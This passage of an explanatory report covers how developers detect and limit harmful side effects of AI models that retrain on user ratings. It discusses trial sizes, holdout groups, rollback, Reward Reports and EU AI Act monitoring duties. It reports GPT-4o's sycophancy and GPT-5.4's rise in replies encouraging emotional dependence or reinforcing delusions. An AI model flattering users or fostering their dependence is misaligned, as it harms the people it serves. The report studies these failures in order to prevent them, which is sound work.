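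(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)² ≈ 42,700.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. With only 1,000 students in each group, the developers would expect 10 cases in one group and 12 in the other, and would have about a 6% chance of finding a significant rise. A trial of the right size would itself do some harm, since about 85 of the 42,700 students with the new version would give up the subject because of it. But releasing the same version to a million students would cause about 2,000 such cases a term.

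A long-running holdout group can be smaller because the group it is compared with is large. If a million students use the assistant, holding the new version back from 20,000 of them gives the same 80% chance of detecting the rise. But by the time the rise can be detected, the other 980,000 will have had the new version for a term.

Measuring gradual outcomes takes far fewer students than measuring rare ones. If the new version lowers scores on the unaided exercises by 0.2 standard deviations, about 390 students in each group are enough to detect the drop. A trial too small to detect a rare disaster can therefore still detect a modest loss of skill across all students. But it might miss a large loss that affects only a few students, because the average would barely change.

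The developers should write down in advance what result will stop the release, so that a bad result is harder to explain away when the ratings look good. If they test for a difference at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19%. Testing at the 0.5% level each time keeps that chance below 5%, but they would need about 72,400 students in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the last check. For a serious harm they might reasonably accept more false alarms, since these only delay an improvement, while a harm that the test misses will continue.

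Holdout groups have drawbacks. Their members miss real improvements, and someone has to maintain the old version. If the old version was already making students reliant, the comparison shows only whether the new one is worse. Frequent model updates also make it hard to isolate the effect of any one update. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so a year-long holdout would have measured only their combined effect.

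### When effects spread between users

The sample-size formula assumes that the version of the assistant one student uses doesn't affect other students. This is false if students copy each other's answers and study habits, or if both versions retrain on the same pool of ratings.

If half of the extra harm spreads to students who still have the old version, their rate rises from 1.0% to 1.1%, while the rate for students with the new version is 1.2%. The comparison then shows a rise of 0.1 percentage points when the true effect is 0.2, and adding more students won't correct this error. Each group would need about 178,000 students just to detect the smaller difference. If the harm spread completely, both groups would have the same higher rate and the comparison would show no effect.

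An effect that spreads from one group to another can also look too large. If a teacher grades on a curve, students with a better assistant lower the other students' grades, and the difference between the groups includes that loss.

The usual remedy is to assign each class or school to a single version and retrain each version only on its own users' ratings. This requires more students, because classmates tend to have similar outcomes. With classes of 30 and a correlation of 0.05 between classmates' outcomes, the number needed in each group rises by a factor of 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, from 42,700 to about 104,600. Even then, a trick for getting full solutions could spread online from one school to another.

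### What OpenAI changed after April 2025

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update includes a list of changes to how it releases models. Until then, the tests that could block a release had focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. The company used its measurements of problems such as invented facts and deception mainly to track progress. OpenAI said it would now:

- treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is indirect and the A/B test looks good;
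- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- give more weight to what experienced staff notice when they chat with a model;
- sometimes let volunteers try a model and comment on it before launch;
- improve its offline tests and A/B tests;
- announce even small updates and describe their known limitations.

Letting testers' unease stop a launch addresses the decision that went wrong in April. The volunteer phase will probably help less with side effects, because people who sign up to test a model are unlikely to resemble the users it could harm most. The list also leaves out holdout groups and measuring what happens to users over time, although OpenAI blamed the episode partly on short-term feedback.

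OpenAI appears to have published no evidence of how well the changes worked, such as the number of launches they have blocked or the rate of sycophancy before and after. The closest evidence is its later work on deployment simulation, which makes progress by counting replies that encourage emotional dependence or reinforce delusions. Both became more common with GPT-5.4, despite a forecast of a slight fall, which shows that testing for a problem before release is not enough to prevent a mispredicted rise. The rates stayed low, however, so the rise doesn't show that the new process failed.

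### Slower retraining and rollback

Developers can also limit how much each week's reactions change the assistant. In the suggested-questions example, students ask 1 + *εθ* questions when the assistant predicts *θ*, and weekly retraining sets the prediction to the latest average. Suppose the developers instead move the prediction only a tenth of the way to that average each week. With *ε* = 1.2, the prediction after ten weeks is 1.1, compared with 26 under full updates. But it still grows without limit, and reaches 26 after about 92 weeks. With *ε* = 0.5, the prediction settles at 2 at either speed.

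Limiting routine retraining gives developers time to notice an effect, but it does not change the direction in which the feedback loop pushes the agent. It helps only if developers use the time to measure something other than ratings. The limit also delays useful corrections, so it needs an exception for urgent repairs, such as when a company learns that its assistant gives dangerous advice.

The quickest repair is a *rollback*, which restores an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. For this to work, developers have to keep the old version ready to run and decide beforehand who may order a rollback.

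Rolling back a model does not undo its effects on users. In the reliance example, a student who has received only answers for 50 exchanges has a reliance of about 0.995. If the developers then restore the version that gives hints, she at first approves of only 30% of the hints, whereas she approved of 90% of the answers. Her ratings therefore make the rollback look like a serious mistake.

The student's reliance falls by a tenth with each hint, and she needs 19 hints before she again prefers them to answers. If the developers resume retraining on ratings before then, the assistant will return to giving answers. They would need to suspend retraining after the rollback, and probably explain to students why the assistant now gives fewer answers. The figure of 19 depends on reliance fading as easily as it grew, which may not be true of a student who has missed a term of practice.

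### A running record of what the system optimises

Over a year, a company may change an assistant's reward, retraining schedule and tests many times, and the people who made the first decisions may leave. Gilbert and colleagues propose *Reward Reports*, documents that developers update for as long as a system is in use. Older formats, such as model cards, describe a trained model at one point in time. A Reward Report also records why the developers chose an objective, what they expected to happen, and what they learned from the results.

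It has six sections. The table shows what the study assistant's report might contain.

| Section | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the assistant, how to contact them, and when the current reward came into use |
| Optimisation intent | The reward is the share of thumbs-up. Scores on unaided exercises are an oversight metric, watched but not rewarded |
| Institutional interface | Which teachers and parents have a say, and how a student can challenge what the assistant does |
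| Implementation | The assistant retrains weekly, with the reason for that frequency and known biases in who rates answers |
| Evaluation | Results before release, how far they apply to real use, and any surprises since |
| System maintenance | A review every term, or at once if unaided scores fall by 3 points, and a log of all changes |

The oversight metric and the *update trigger*, the event that forces an early review, matter most for mispredicted side effects. They commit the developers in advance to watching something the agent is not optimising, and to acting when it changes. The developers keep the metric out of the reward because if the assistant trained on the exercise scores, it might learn to raise them without teaching much else, and the scores would no longer be an independent check.

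Gilbert and colleagues wrote a sample report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta released in 2022 that was designed to improve using feedback from its users. They corresponded with its designers and based the report partly on documents Meta had already published. Writing it raised questions that model cards do not cover, such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make it take the chatbot offline, and who could veto its operation.

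The example shows that outsiders can write such a report with the developer's help, but it is not evidence that having one reduces harm. A company can also fill in every section and ignore the answers. The reports are most likely to help if someone outside the team, such as a regulator or a group of teachers, can read the log and demand a review. Gilbert and colleagues suggest that a stakeholder group's demand for an audit could trigger an update.

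### Legal duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act makes some monitoring compulsory for systems it classes as high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* requires the provider to collect and analyse data on such a system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and to use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risk.

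One of those requirements concerns feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs affect what it later takes in. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release must design them to minimise the chance of such loops and take measures against any that remain.

The wording applies more clearly to a system that retrains on its own biased answers than to one that changes its users. The study assistant's answers could all be correct and unbiased while students lost the habit of practising. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies other legal shortcomings in the same article and interprets robustness as resilience against disruptions to performance. Under that interpretation, an assistant that works as its developers intended might count as robust even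 if it harms its users.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment published in July 2026 moved the start date for high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the new date covers the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the requirements and the rules for classifying systems. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it probably has little practical effect on these systems before then, because its monitoring is meant to check compliance with those requirements.

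Many of the agents discussed here may never fall under these rules. Annex III lists particular uses, including evaluating what students have learned, so a school that used the study assistant for grading would probably be using a high-risk system. Ordinary homework help or companionship is not in itself on the list.

The Act has separate rules for serious incidents, which include malfunctions that lead to death or serious damage to health, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A gradual loss of skill would hardly qualify, so a regulator would be more likely to learn of it through the provider's monitoring plan. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, and could use them to ask providers to measure effects on users as well as the system's performance.
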